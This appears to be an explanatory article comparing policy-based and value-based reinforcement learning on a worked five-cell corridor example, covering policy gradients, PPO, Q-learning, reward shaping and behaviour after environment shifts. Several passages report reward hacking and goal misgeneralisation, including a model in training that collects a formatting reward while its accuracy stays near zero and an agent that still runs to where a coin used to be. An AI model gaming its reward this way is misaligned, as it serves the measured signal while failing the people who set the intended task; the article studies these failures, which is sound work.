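# Policy-Based and Value-Based Reinforcement Learning: Behaviour and Goals When the Environment Changes

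## States, rewards, values and goals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot arm, and after each action it receives a number, the reward. A learning algorithm uses these rewards to change the agent so that, over many attempts, it collects more total reward. The two main families of these algorithms are policy-based and value-based. Policy-based methods directly adjust the agent's rule for choosing actions, making an action more likely when high reward has followed it. Value-based methods estimate how much reward each action will lead to, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

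A policy-based agent and a value-based agent can behave identically as long as the environment stays the same. Their behaviour can differ if the environment changes after training, for example if a floor becomes slippery or a camera is moved to a new angle. Working out what each agent does then requires a few precisely defined terms. Most of them are standard, but "goal" is harder to define and needs more care.

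### The terms, in a corridor of five cells

Researchers usually describe the environment as a Markov decision process. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. At time t the agent is in state Sₜ and takes action Aₜ. It then receives a reward Rₜ₊₁ and moves to a new state Sₜ₊₁. The probability of moving to s′ after taking action a in state s is P(s′ | s, a). These transition probabilities are the environment's dynamics. "Markov" means that they depend only on the present state and action, so a state has to contain everything about the past that affects the future.

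The running example is a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. Leaving through the exit beside cell 1 gives a reward of 4, and leaving through the exit beside cell 5 gives 2. Every other step gives no reward. The states are the cells. The actions "left" and "right" move the agent one cell at a time, except that an agent in cell 1 can only leave by the left exit. An episode, meaning one run from start to finish, ends when the agent leaves the corridor.

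The agent receives an observation o, which may not fully reveal the state. In state s, observation o occurs with probability p(o | s). If the agent can read the cell number, the observation is equivalent to the state. If it could sense only whether an exit is next to it, cells 2, 3 and 4 would look the same, and an agent without memory would have to treat them the same way.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, π(a | s). For example, "always go left" is a policy with π(left | s) = 1 in every state. When the agent cannot observe the full state, the policy instead takes as input either the current observation or the whole history of observations and actions so far.

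The return is the sum of future rewards, with later rewards discounted:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1, and in the corridor it is 0.9. An agent that walks left from cell 3 receives 0, then 0, then 4, so its return is 0.9² × 4 = 3.24. The discount can determine which behaviour is best. With a discount of 0.8, the walk from cell 5 to the left exit would have a return of only 4 × 0.8⁴, about 1.64, so leaving at once on the right for 2 would be better.

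A value function gives the return to be expected, either from a state or from an action in a state:

Vπ(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]

Qπ(s, a) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a]

E is the average over chance, and π is included because the value depends on how the agent acts afterwards. Under "always go left", cells 1 to 5 have the values 4, 3.6, 3.24, 2.916 and 2.624. Under "go right wherever possible", the rewards are the same, but cells 2 to 5 have the values 1.458, 1.62, 1.8 and 2. Cell 1 still has the value 4 because the agent has no choice there.

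To show that going left is best everywhere, one can use the Bellman optimality equation, which the best possible values V∗ satisfy:

V∗(s) = max over a of { R(s, a) + γ E[V∗(s′)] }

In words, the best value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted best value of the next state. We can check the values of "always go left" cell by cell. In cell 3, left gives 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.24 and right gives 0.9 × 2.916 = 2.624. In cell 5, left gives 0.9 × 2.916 = 2.624 and the right exit gives 2. Left gives the higher value in every cell that offers a choice, so the values satisfy the equation and the policy is optimal.

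| Cell | Best return after "left" | Best return after "right" | Return from going right all the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | not available | not available |
| 2 | 3.6 | 2.916 | 1.458 |
| 3 | 3.24 | 2.624 | 1.62 |
| 4 | 2.916 | 2.362 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.624 | 2 | 2 |

Q is the return from taking one action and then following the policy. In the third column, going right from cell 4 has a value of 2.362 because the agent steps right once, into cell 5, and then takes the best option, which is to turn round and walk to the left exit. Continuing to the right exit instead would return 1.8.

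### Reward, value and goal

The reward for stepping from cell 3 to cell 2 is 0, and the value of cell 3 is 3.24. The reward comes from the environment and concerns that single step, while the value is a prediction of all future reward from cell 3. A learning agent starts with an estimate of this value, which may be far off, and training is supposed to improve it.

A designer can choose a reward badly, although a reward cannot be mistaken in the way a prediction can. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model in training that earns some reward for correct answers and some for putting its answer in a box. On problems it cannot yet solve, the model can still earn the formatting reward, and it soon collects nearly all of it while its accuracy stays close to zero. The optimisation has succeeded, but the reward measured something other than what the designer meant.

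A goal, unlike a state, reward or value, describes what behaviour aims at. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, count behaviour as consistent with a goal when it can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well without further tuning. They add that the agent need not represent the goal internally or want to pursue it. On this definition, more than one goal can fit the same behaviour. An agent that walks left from every cell is consistent with both "leave by the exit with the largest reward" and "leave by the left exit", which cannot be distinguished in the corridor as it stands.

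Two further terms follow. The intended goal is what the training reward was meant to make the agent pursue. The behavioural goal is the one that best describes what the agent does, whether or not anything inside the agent represents it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the idea a formal version by comparing two explanations of an observed path τ through the environment. One explanation is that the path comes from an agent optimising some unknown reward function R. Its probability is a weighted sum over the candidates:

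p(τ | agent) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

Here η(R) is the prior probability of each reward function R. The rival explanation is that the path comes from a "device", a fixed rule that optimises nothing. A similar sum over possible rules gives the path's probability under this explanation. If the agent explanation gives the path a higher probability on average, the behaviour counts as goal-directed. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that each reward function is the one being pursued, and this probability may be spread over several goals.

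A value-based agent acts on its value function, but that function alone does not identify the agent's goal. For example, the estimated value of going left from cell 3 is 3.24. The number alone is not enough to tell that it represents a reward of 4 on the third step, or that the reward comes from an exit.

### Policies, values and models

That last point also separates two distinctions that people often confuse. One is between learning a policy directly and learning an action-value function. The other, which Zitouni and colleagues state separately, is between methods that use an explicit model of the environment's dynamics and methods that do not. A value function lets an agent act as if it had looked ahead, but it is not a model, because it holds no information about which cell comes after which.

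The corridor has nine combinations of cell and action, one for cell 1 and two for each of the other cells. For each combination, a model-free value-based agent could store an estimate of return, while a model-free policy-based agent could store a probability. A model-based planner would instead store facts such as that "left" in cell 3 leads to cell 2 and that the left exit gives a reward of 4, and would use them to compute what to do.

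Designers can combine these approaches. They can use a model to generate practice runs for a policy, or have an agent plan a few steps ahead and use a value function to estimate how good the resulting state is. Policy-based and value-based methods also overlap. Actor-critic methods, for example, train a policy (the actor) with the help of a learned value function (the critic). Zitouni and colleagues place them among the methods that learn a policy directly, which makes sense if methods are classified by the part that chooses the actions.

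### What can change, and when

Distribution shift is a difference, whatever its cause, between the situations an agent meets in training and those it meets afterwards. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) split a single step of interaction into five components that can each change: the starting state, the observations, the way a policy is put into practice, the dynamics and the rewards.

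Shifts in the corridor mainly differ in whether they change observations, dynamics or rewards. In an observation shift, p(o | s) changes but the corridor stays the same. For example, someone might renumber the cells from right to left, so that an agent in cell 5 now observes "1". In a dynamics shift, P(s′ | s, a) changes, so a step to the left might sometimes leave the agent where it was. In a reward shift, the cells and passages stay the same but the exits give different rewards. A shift does not always do harm, since an agent that goes left whatever it observes will earn the same reward after the renumbering as before.

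Experiments can isolate one kind of change. For example, *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) varies physical properties such as gravity and friction while keeping the reward function fixed. Outside the laboratory, the kinds of change tend to occur together. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the example of a self-driving car. A new city changes the starting states, weather and light change the observations, a different road surface changes the dynamics, and a new destination changes the reward. A robot that moves from simulation to the real world is likely to face new dynamics and new observations but keep the same reward.

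Researchers have not studied the kinds of shift equally. The survey lists 55 test environments, of which 42 vary the starting state, 29 the observations, 20 the rewards and 19 the dynamics. Only one varies the dynamics alone, and none varies the reward alone. The imbalance is partly because redrawing a simulator's graphics is easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics. The count is some years old, but it suggests why evidence that isolates the effect of reward shifts may be hard to find. The uneven coverage matters because, as Wibowo and colleagues warn, robustness to one kind of shift does not establish robustness to another.

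The situations an agent encounters can also change because the agent itself has changed. An agent that always starts in cell 3 and learns to go left will stop visiting cells 4 and 5, even though the corridor has not changed. Wibowo and colleagues distinguish these effects of learning from changes in the environment.

It also matters whether the agent is still learning when the environment changes. A frozen agent, whose parameters no longer update, has to cope using what it learned in training. An agent that is still learning can do badly at first and recover, so its evaluation should cover how far its performance falls and how long it takes to recover. The survey gives practical reasons for freezing an agent. Learning by trial and error in the real world is often unsafe and slow, and if a system has to pass an expensive audit, every update may require a new one.

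A frozen agent can still adjust its behaviour within an episode if its policy has memory, because the policy's input includes what has happened so far. But rewards no longer update the agent, so changing the rewards at the exits will not change its behaviour unless its observations contain some information about those rewards.

### Two ways to fail

A capability failure occurs when an agent loses its skills after a shift and no longer behaves competently. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills after a shift but uses them to pursue an unintended goal.

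Shah and colleagues produced a capability failure by turning an agent's observations upside down. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in a simulated landscape, and after the flip it got stuck near the top of the map. The agents of Langosco and colleagues failed in the other way. One had learned to fetch a coin at the right-hand end of a game level, and it still ran capably to that end after the coin had moved. Training had rewarded it only for getting the coin, so this failure did not come from a badly chosen reward, unlike the failure with the boxed answers.

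Shah and colleagues also require that the agent still be capable of the intended goal in the new setting. They provisionally define "capable" as needing only a little tuning to perform the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. Without this condition, an agent that could no longer do the intended task but still behaved in an orderly way would count as having the wrong goal, even though its problem was a lack of skill.

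A remedy for one of these failures can make the other worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with separate models of the environment's dynamics and of reward. Improving the dynamics model would probably reduce capability failures. But if the reward model is systematically biased, the same improvement could worsen goal misgeneralisation, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

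## Learning which action to take, and learning what each action will bring

An agent's behaviour after the environment changes depends on what it learned in training. The corridor is small enough that we can work through both policy-based and value-based learning by hand.

### The policy gradient

A policy-based method starts with a policy that has adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. It adjusts these parameters to increase J(θ), the average return of an agent that follows the policy. It estimates the gradient ∇J, which gives the rate at which J changes as each parameter increases, and moves the parameters a small step in the direction of the gradient.

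J depends on the environment's dynamics, which the agent does not know, but a short calculation removes them. Let p(τ) be the probability of a path τ through the environment and G(τ) its return. J is the sum of p(τ)G(τ) over all paths. The gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p, so

∇J = Σ G(τ) ∇p(τ) = E[G(τ) ∇log p(τ)]

The probability of a path is a product of the probabilities of the starting state, of each action and of each transition. Its logarithm is therefore a sum, and only the action terms contain θ. The other terms vanish from the gradient, which leaves

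∇J = E[G(τ) Σₜ ∇log π(Aₜ | Sₜ)]

The agent can estimate the right-hand side by acting and recording what happens. An action cannot affect earlier rewards, so multiplying the term for step t by only the rewards that follow it, γᵗGₜ, gives a less noisy estimate with the same average.

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave this kind of rule a general form and named it REINFORCE. After a reward r, the learner changes each parameter by

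α (r − b) ∂log π / ∂θ

Here α is the learning rate, π is the probability of the action the agent took, and b is a baseline, which may be any number that does not depend on that action. Williams proved that the average update never points against the gradient of expected reward. If all parameters share one learning rate, the average update is proportional to the gradient. Most of his analysis concerns tasks in which a reward immediately follows each action. For longer tasks, he added a version that updates the parameters at the end of each episode and credits every action in it with the same final reward.

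Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, expressed the gradient through action values. Their policy gradient theorem is

∇J = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a | s) Qπ(s, a)

where d(s) is the expected number of visits to state s, with later visits discounted. The proof starts from the fact that a state's value is the average of its action values, weighted by the policy. Changing θ changes this average through the action probabilities in that state and also through the values of the states that follow. The effect on later states has the same form as the original problem, one step further on, so Sutton and colleagues expand it repeatedly until only direct effects on action probabilities remain. The result contains no derivative of d(s). This is convenient, because a learner would find it hard to measure how a change of policy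 alters the states it visits.

### The gradient in cell 5

Suppose the policy holds two preferences for each cell, h_left and h_right, and turns them into probabilities with the softmax function:

p = π(left | s) = exp(h_left) / (exp(h_left) + exp(h_right))

A small increase in h_left raises p at the rate p(1 − p) and lowers the probability of going right at the same rate. Putting both rates into the theorem gives the gradient for a single visit to the cell:

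∂J/∂h_left = p(1 − p)(Q_left − Q_right)

In cell 5, going right has a value of 2, and going left has a value of 2.624 if the agent also goes left in all the other cells. At p = 0.5 the gradient is 0.25 × 0.624, or about 0.156, so learning raises the preference for left.

The factor p(1 − p) shrinks as the agent becomes more certain. At p = 0.01, the same difference in value gives a gradient of only 0.006. An agent that is nearly certain of the worse action is therefore slow to correct its mistake.

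This can happen even in the corridor. For an untrained agent with p = 0.5 in every cell, cell 4 has a value of only 1.67. Going left from cell 5 is worth 0.9 × 1.67, about 1.50, which is less than the 2 at the right exit. At the start of training, the gradient therefore favours going right in cell 5, although it already favours going left in cells 2, 3 and 4. As behaviour in those cells improves, the value of cell 4 rises, and once it passes 2.22 the gradient in cell 5 changes sign. How long the correction takes depends on how probable going right has become in cell 5 by then. Sutton and colleagues proved convergence to a locally optimal policy, meaning one that no small change improves.

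### Baselines and advantages

The gradient of 0.156 is an average, and no single update matches it. Without a baseline, an agent in cell 5 with p = 0.5 that goes left multiplies its return of 2.624 by 1 − p, so h_left rises by 1.312 times the learning rate. If it goes right, it multiplies its return of 2 by −p, so h_left falls by the learning rate. This update makes going right more likely, even though it is the worse action, because its return is positive.

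Subtracting a baseline removes much of this noise. The action probabilities in a state always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to 0, and subtracting the same baseline for every action leaves the average update unchanged. The usual baseline is the state's value, which is 2.312 in cell 5 at p = 0.5. An action's advantage is its value minus the state's value, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which here is +0.312 for left and −0.312 for right. With this baseline, sampling either action raises h_left by 0.156.

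Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, prove a more general result for choices among finitely many actions with fixed rewards and a single best action. With the exact value as baseline, every update after some point raises the probability of the best action. Without a baseline, if any worse action has a positive reward, some updates will keep lowering that probability however long training continues. Both learners converge to the same policy, but their policies can be very different after any finite amount of training.

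### PPO's clipped objective

A plain policy-gradient update needs experience from the current policy, so after each small step the old data are, strictly speaking, out of date. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, makes it possible to take several steps on the same batch. It compares the new probability of each recorded action with the probability under the policy that collected the data:

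ρ = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

PPO then maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

The clip function replaces any ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε, and any ratio above 1 + ε with 1 + ε. A common setting is ε = 0.2. Suppose that in cell 5 the old probability of left was 0.5 and the agent went left, which has an advantage of 0.312. Raising the probability of left increases the objective until that probability reaches 0.6. Beyond that the clipped term is constant, so this sample stops contributing to the gradient. A sample of going right, which has a negative advantage, stops contributing at the same point, when the probability of right has fallen to 0.4.

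The minimum matters when an update has moved the probability in the wrong direction. If the probability of left had dropped to 0.3, the ratio would be 0.6, and the minimum would select the unclipped term, 0.6A, over the clipped term, 0.8A. The sample would therefore still push the probability back up. Clipping does not strictly limit the policy, because all states share the same weights in a neural network, and updates for other states can push the probability of left in cell 5 past 0.6.

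### Q-learning

A value-based method leaves the policy implicit and tries to learn Q∗, the value of each action when the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. To derive an equation for it, split the return into the next reward and the rest, Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁. After the first step, the best the agent can do from the new state s′ is to take the action with the highest value there. Averaging over chance gives the Bellman optimality equation for actions:

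Q∗(s, a) = E[R + γ max over a′ of Q∗(s′, a′)]

This equation has only one solution. If two tables of estimates differ by at most some amount, the right-hand sides computed from them differ by at most γ times that amount. Repeating the calculation therefore brings any starting table towards the same answer. Watkins and Dayan (1992) note in *Q-Learning* that Q∗ is unique even when several policies are optimal.

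Computing the average over chance requires the transition probabilities. Q-learning, which Watkins had introduced in 1989, replaces the average with samples. After taking action a in state s, receiving r and arriving in s′, the learner updates a single entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

The expression in square brackets is the target. It contains the learner's own estimate for the next state, and updating one estimate from another in this way is called bootstrapping. Unlike REINFORCE, the learner doesn't have to wait for the end of the episode to update, but each update moves information about a distant reward back by only one step.

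The table shows how the reward of 4 spreads through the estimates along the corridor, giving the highest estimate in each cell. All nine estimates start at 0, and the learning rate is 1. Each sweep updates every estimate once, using the values from the previous sweep.

| After sweep | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.6 | 0 | 1.8 | 2 |
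| 3 | 4 | 3.6 | 3.24 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.6 | 3.24 | 2.916 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 3.6 | 3.24 | 2.916 | 2.624 |

The smaller reward affects the estimates for cell 4 first, so going right has the highest estimate there after sweeps 2 and 3. The larger reward affects them in the fourth sweep, and the choice in cell 4 switches to left. The choice in cell 5 also switches to left in the fifth sweep. After that, only the estimate for going right from cell 4 is still wrong, and the sixth sweep raises it from 1.8 to 2.362.

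A real agent updates its estimates only for the steps it takes. If it repeatedly walks from cell 5 to the left exit, the first walk changes only the estimate in cell 1, the second also changes the one in cell 2, and the estimate in cell 5 doesn't change until the fifth walk. REINFORCE would credit all the steps after a single walk. But Q-learning can learn about going left from an agent that acts in some other way, even at random, because each update needs only one recorded step.

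The agent still has to try going left. If it starts in cell 5, leaves by the right exit and afterwards always takes the action with the highest estimate, it will compare 2 for right with 0 for left and never go left. Designers therefore usually make the agent choose a random action some of the time. Watkins and Dayan's convergence proof assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, that rewards are bounded, and that learning rates shrink, but not so fast that learning stalls. The proof applies to a table with a separate entry for each state and action.

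In their proof, Watkins and Dayan treat each recorded step as a card and stack the cards in order. They define an artificial environment in which taking an action means searching down the stack for a card with the same state and action, possibly skipping some at random, and replaying what happened there. The current Q-learning estimates are exactly the optimal values in this artificial environment. As the stack grows, the artificial environment's rewards and transitions approach the real ones, and the estimates approach Q∗. The estimates therefore reflect the environment that produced the cards, and they change only when new cards are added.

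### From tables to deep Q-networks

A video game has far too many screens for a table, so a neural network has to estimate Q. Changing the network's weights to correct one estimate changes many others, including those used as targets. Sutton and colleagues cite examples in which Q-learning failed to settle on any policy, even in simple environments with simple approximators. They connect this failure with the way that choosing the highest estimate can change the action abruptly. If the estimate for going left in cell 5 drifts from 2.01 to 1.99, the action flips, whereas a small change in the parameters of a softmax policy changes the probabilities only slightly.

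In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind made the combination work on Atari games with the deep Q-network, or DQN. Wang, You and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Software Engineering*, date the rise of deep reinforcement learning from this result. The network takes recent screens as input and outputs one value per action. Training reduces the squared error

[ r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ) ]²

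Two additions made this stable enough to work. The first is a replay memory, which stores many recorded steps and supplies random samples of them for training. Consecutive screens look alike, and random sampling prevents the network from fitting whatever the agent has seen in the last few seconds. Watkins and Dayan had already pointed out that a learner can reuse recorded steps. The second is a target network, an older copy of the weights, θ⁻, which computes the targets. It stays fixed for thousands of steps at a time, so the targets do not move with every update.

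Mnih and colleagues also capped positive rewards at 1 so that one learning rate would suit games with very different scores. This can change which behaviour is best. In the corridor, both exits would then give 1, so an agent in cell 4 or 5 should leave on the right. Another problem is that the maximum in the target tends to select estimates that are too high.

### What each learner stores

After training in the corridor, the policy-based learner holds two preferences for each of the four cells that offer a choice. Only the difference between them matters, since adding 10 to both leaves the probabilities unchanged. The size of that difference is a poor guide to rewards. The gradient p(1 − p)(Q_left − Q_right) stays positive as long as left is better, so the difference keeps growing, ever more slowly, for as long as training runs. A large difference may therefore result from a long training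 run rather than a large advantage.

The value-based learner stores nine numbers, each a prediction of future reward. Its estimate for going left from cell 5 is 2.624, but would have been 3.281 if the reward at the left exit had been 5. The best policy would have been the same, because going left from every cell is optimal whenever that reward is above about 3.05.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study this loss of information in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They ask which reward functions remain possible when one knows only something computed from the reward, such as the agent's behaviour. They show that if two reward functions produce the same object, such as Q∗, they also produce the same result for anything computed from that object. An optimal policy follows from Q∗, so two reward functions with the same Q∗ always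 have the same optimal policies, but two with the same optimal policy can have different values of Q∗. Someone who knows the transition probabilities can also recover the expected reward of each action from Q∗ by subtracting the discounted best value of the next state. For going left in cell 5, this gives the correct reward, 2.624 − 0.9 × 2.916 ≈ 0. A model-free agent cannot do this calculation because it has no transition probabilities.

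Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a large family of reward functions that have the same optimal policies. They were studying reward shaping, in which a designer adds extra rewards to speed up learning. The agent may then collect the extra rewards and neglect the task. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on their work titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a simulated bicycle that drove in circles around its starting point because its designers rewarded it for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away. Similarly, if the agent in the corridor receives a bonus of 1 for each step into a cell further left and no penalty for stepping back, its best policy is to shuttle between cells 2 and 3 for ever.

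Ng and colleagues avoid the trap with a potential, a number Φ(s) for each state. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

so any gain from moving to a state with a higher potential is lost on the way back. To see why the best policy survives, subtract Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman optimality equation. With the extra reward included, the equation holds again for the shifted values Q∗(s, a) − Φ(s). The shift is the same for every action in a state, so the order of the actions does not change.

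If Φ equals the optimal value of each cell, and 0 outside the corridor, the reward for leaving by the left exit becomes 4 − 4 = 0. Every other step to the left also gives 0, and steps to the right give penalties between 0.55 and 0.68. Leaving by the left exit now earns no more than any other step to the left, but the optimal policy and the advantages are the same as with the original reward. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a value-based learner can get the same effect without any extra reward by using the potentials as its initial estimates. This learner and one trained with the extra reward make the same updates throughout, and for a broad class of policies they behave identically.

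Ng and colleagues also showed that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, only changes of this kind are guaranteed to preserve the best policy whatever the dynamics. Raising the left-hand reward from 4 to 5 is not such a change, and it preserves the best policy only because the corridor is short. In a corridor of eight cells, an agent at the far right would get a return of 4 × 0.9⁷, about 1.91, by walking to the left exit, so it should take the reward of 2 on the right. With a left-hand reward of 5, the return would be 2.39, so the agent should go left. In the five-cell training corridor, both reward functions lead to the same policy, so we cannot tell from the policy alone which one produced it.

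### Actors and critics

Most modern policy-based methods train a critic alongside the policy, or actor. In the simplest case the critic estimates V. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, it computes

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The error δ is the critic's estimate of the return after the step, r + γV(s′), minus its estimate before the step, V(s). The actor changes its parameters in proportion to δ ∇log π(a | s), and the critic moves V(s) towards r + γV(s′). Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2025) derive both updates in *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* as approximations of exact planning methods, with samples in place of averages and a network in place of a table.

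In cell 5 at p = 0.5, an accurate critic gives the advantages found earlier, 0.9 × 2.916 − 2.312 = +0.312 for a step to the left and 2 − 2.312 = −0.312 for a step to the right. Now suppose the critic underestimates cell 4's value as 2. Going left then appears to be worth only 1.8, so the critic's error signal is negative and makes that step less likely. An error in the next state's value can push the actor in the wrong direction like this because it does not cancel in the average, whereas an error in the baseline does cancel and only adds noise. Sutton and colleagues proved that an approximate critic can still give the exact gradient, but only if its features match the policy's in a particular way and its training has converged.

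PPO normally uses a critic too. It collects a batch of experience, computes an advantage for each action by combining the values of δ over several later steps, and puts these advantages into the clipped objective. The critic does not choose actions, so deleting it after training would not change the agent's behaviour. The critic of an agent like the coin-fetching one in the previous section is therefore only indirect evidence about what guides the agent's behaviour.

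The critic can still strongly affect which policy the actor learns. Liu and colleagues studied agents that train on many versions of a task at once with a single critic. The same observation can have a high value in an easy version and a low value in a hard one, so a critic that cannot tell the versions apart has to predict something in between. In one of their examples, three actions earn 1, 0.8 and 0.6 in the easy version and 0.4, 0.2 and 0 in the hard one. If all actions and both versions are equally likely, the shared value is 0.5. Learning then reinforces even the worst action in the easy version, because it earns more than 0.5, and makes even the best action in the hard version less likely, because it earns less.

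To address this, they gave the critic, but not the actor, a number identifying the training environment. In a simulated walking task, this raised the average return on unseen terrain from 90.7 to 155.6 with one critic design and to 190.4 with another. Across the 16 games of Procgen, a benchmark with procedurally generated levels, the same two designs raised the combined score on unseen levels by 21.2% and 40.8%. The actor's inputs were the same in every version, so the improvement came through the training updates.

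Many PPO implementations add a second link between the actor and the critic by having them share the early layers of a network, so the critic's training also shapes the features that the policy uses.

### When the two families coincide

In 2017 two groups showed that policy-based and value-based methods become mathematically equivalent if the objective includes a bonus for randomness in the policy. This bonus is the policy's entropy in each state, −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), multiplied by a temperature T. Entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely.

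For a single state with fixed action values, the best policy has to balance value against entropy. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one action to another can no longer help, which requires Q(s, a) − T log π(a | s) to be the same for every action. Calling that common number V(s) gives

Q(s, a) = V(s) + T log π(a | s)

and, because the probabilities sum to 1,

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/T) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/T)

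V(s) = T log Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/T)

The last line is a "soft" version of the maximum. Skalse and colleagues define the soft Q-function by replacing the maximum in the Bellman optimality equation with this expression. If we treat the values 2.624 and 2 in cell 5 as fixed, the agent goes left with probability 0.78 at T = 0.5 and 0.998 at T = 0.1. As T approaches 0, the agent takes the action with the highest value.

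When the objective includes entropy, the policy's preference for one action over another no longer grows without limit. The difference between the two actions' log-probabilities settles at the difference between their values, divided by T. The policy now stores how much better one action is than another, but still not the value of either, because V(s) cancels in the subtraction.

Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, showed that the learning updates match as well. Take one network that represents Q as V + T log π, and let y = r + γV(s′) be a fixed target. The gradient of the squared error ½(Q − y)² is

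(V + T log π − y)(∇V + T ∇log π)

Averaging this over actions drawn from π gives two parts. The part containing ∇log π is the policy gradient, with an entropy bonus and with V as its baseline, multiplied by −T. The sign is negative because Q-learning reduces an error while the policy gradient raises a return. The part containing ∇V is the usual update for a critic. A step of soft Q-learning is therefore an actor-critic step with particular weights on its two parts. In Atari experiments, the three researchers built a Q-learning method whose learning curve closely followed that of an actor-critic method.

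Nachum and colleagues, in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, reached a related result by another route. When transitions are deterministic, the optimal policy and values satisfy

V(s) − γV(s′) = r − T log π(a | s)

for every action, whether or not the current policy would choose it. Adding up such equations along a path gives a training signal that also works with old data or with another agent's experience.

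The updates match only if the temperature is above 0, the policy and the values come from the same parameters, and the actions come from the current policy. Ordinary DQN takes the highest estimate and trains on old experience, while PPO clips its updates and gives its critic a separate output. Neither meets these conditions, so we should not expect a DQN agent and a PPO agent to pass through the same policies in training.

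Two learners that reach the same solution on the training states could still differ on other states. In the five cells, the policy network has to learn only "left", a constant, while the value network has to fit numbers that fall from 4 to 2.624. The algebra does not determine what either network outputs for a sixth cell. Ståhlberg and colleagues observe that a policy is often easier to express than a value function with the same features. They also discuss Blocksworld, a standard planning problem about rearranging stacks of blocks. General policies can solve Blocksworld problems of any size, but none of them always finds the shortest solution, because finding it is computationally intractable. An agent could use exact optimal values to find the shortest solution, so those values must be just as hard to compute. However, an agent can also act well on inexact values if they rank its options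 correctly, so this does not show that policy networks generalise better in every task.

### Where each family is in use

Value-based methods remain common when there are only a few actions to choose from. Wang and colleagues reviewed 115 studies of reinforcement learning in software engineering and found many that use Q-learning to test programs. A tester chooses among discrete actions such as tapping a button, and the program under test changes too often for anyone to specify its transition probabilities. Q-learning doesn't need these probabilities and takes little computation.

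Finding the action with the highest estimate is much less convenient for a robot arm, whose motors can take any setting within a range. It requires solving an optimisation problem at every step, whereas a policy can output the setting directly. Actor-critic methods are the usual choice for such tasks. Some, including soft actor-critic, train the actor to choose actions with high values under a learned Q-function, so they have features of both families.

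Ståhlberg and colleagues used actor-critic learning for planning problems with varying numbers of objects and obtained policies that generalised almost as well as those from combinatorial methods. They note that policy gradients also apply where the state is hard to define, and give ChatGPT as an example. Developers of language models rely mainly on policy-based methods, sometimes without a critic. In 1999, by contrast, Sutton and colleagues wrote that REINFORCE had attracted little attention because it learned much more slowly than methods with value functions.

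## When rewards or dynamics change after training

The corridor example shows a flaw in the argument that a value-based agent should cope with a change of reward better than a policy-based agent. According to this argument, a value-based agent chooses actions by estimating how much reward they will bring, so it should choose differently if an outcome becomes worse. A policy only maps observations to actions and has no estimate to revise.

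Suppose a policy-based agent and a value-based agent have both learned to go left from every cell. The reward at the left exit then falls from 4 to 1, while the right exit still gives 2. The agents keep learning for a while, but every episode starts in cell 1, where the only possible action is to leave by the left exit. We then stop their learning and start them in the other cells. Going right is now best in cells 2 to 5. Even from cell 2, going right has a return of 0.9³ × 2 = 1.458, compared with 0.9 for going left.

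The softmax policy still goes left in all four cells. The agent has no choice of action in cell 1, so the policy has no preferences to adjust there. Its preferences in other cells change only when the agent visits them. If the agent has a critic, the critic's value for cell 1 falls to 1, but the critic does not choose actions.

The Q-learner also still goes left. Its estimate for leaving cell 1 falls from 4 to 1, but its estimate for going left from cell 2 stays at 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, based on the old reward, until it takes that step again. In cell 2 it therefore compares an outdated 3.6 for left with an outdated 2.916 for right. The algorithm doesn't check whether its estimates are consistent, so it now values being in cell 1 at 1 and stepping into cell 1 at 3.6.

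A model-based planner switches to going right in all four cells. Its visits to cell 1 change only the left exit's reward in its model, and it recomputes the values when it next has to act. If we had stopped its learning before the visits to cell 1, its model would still contain a reward of 4 and it would go left like the others.

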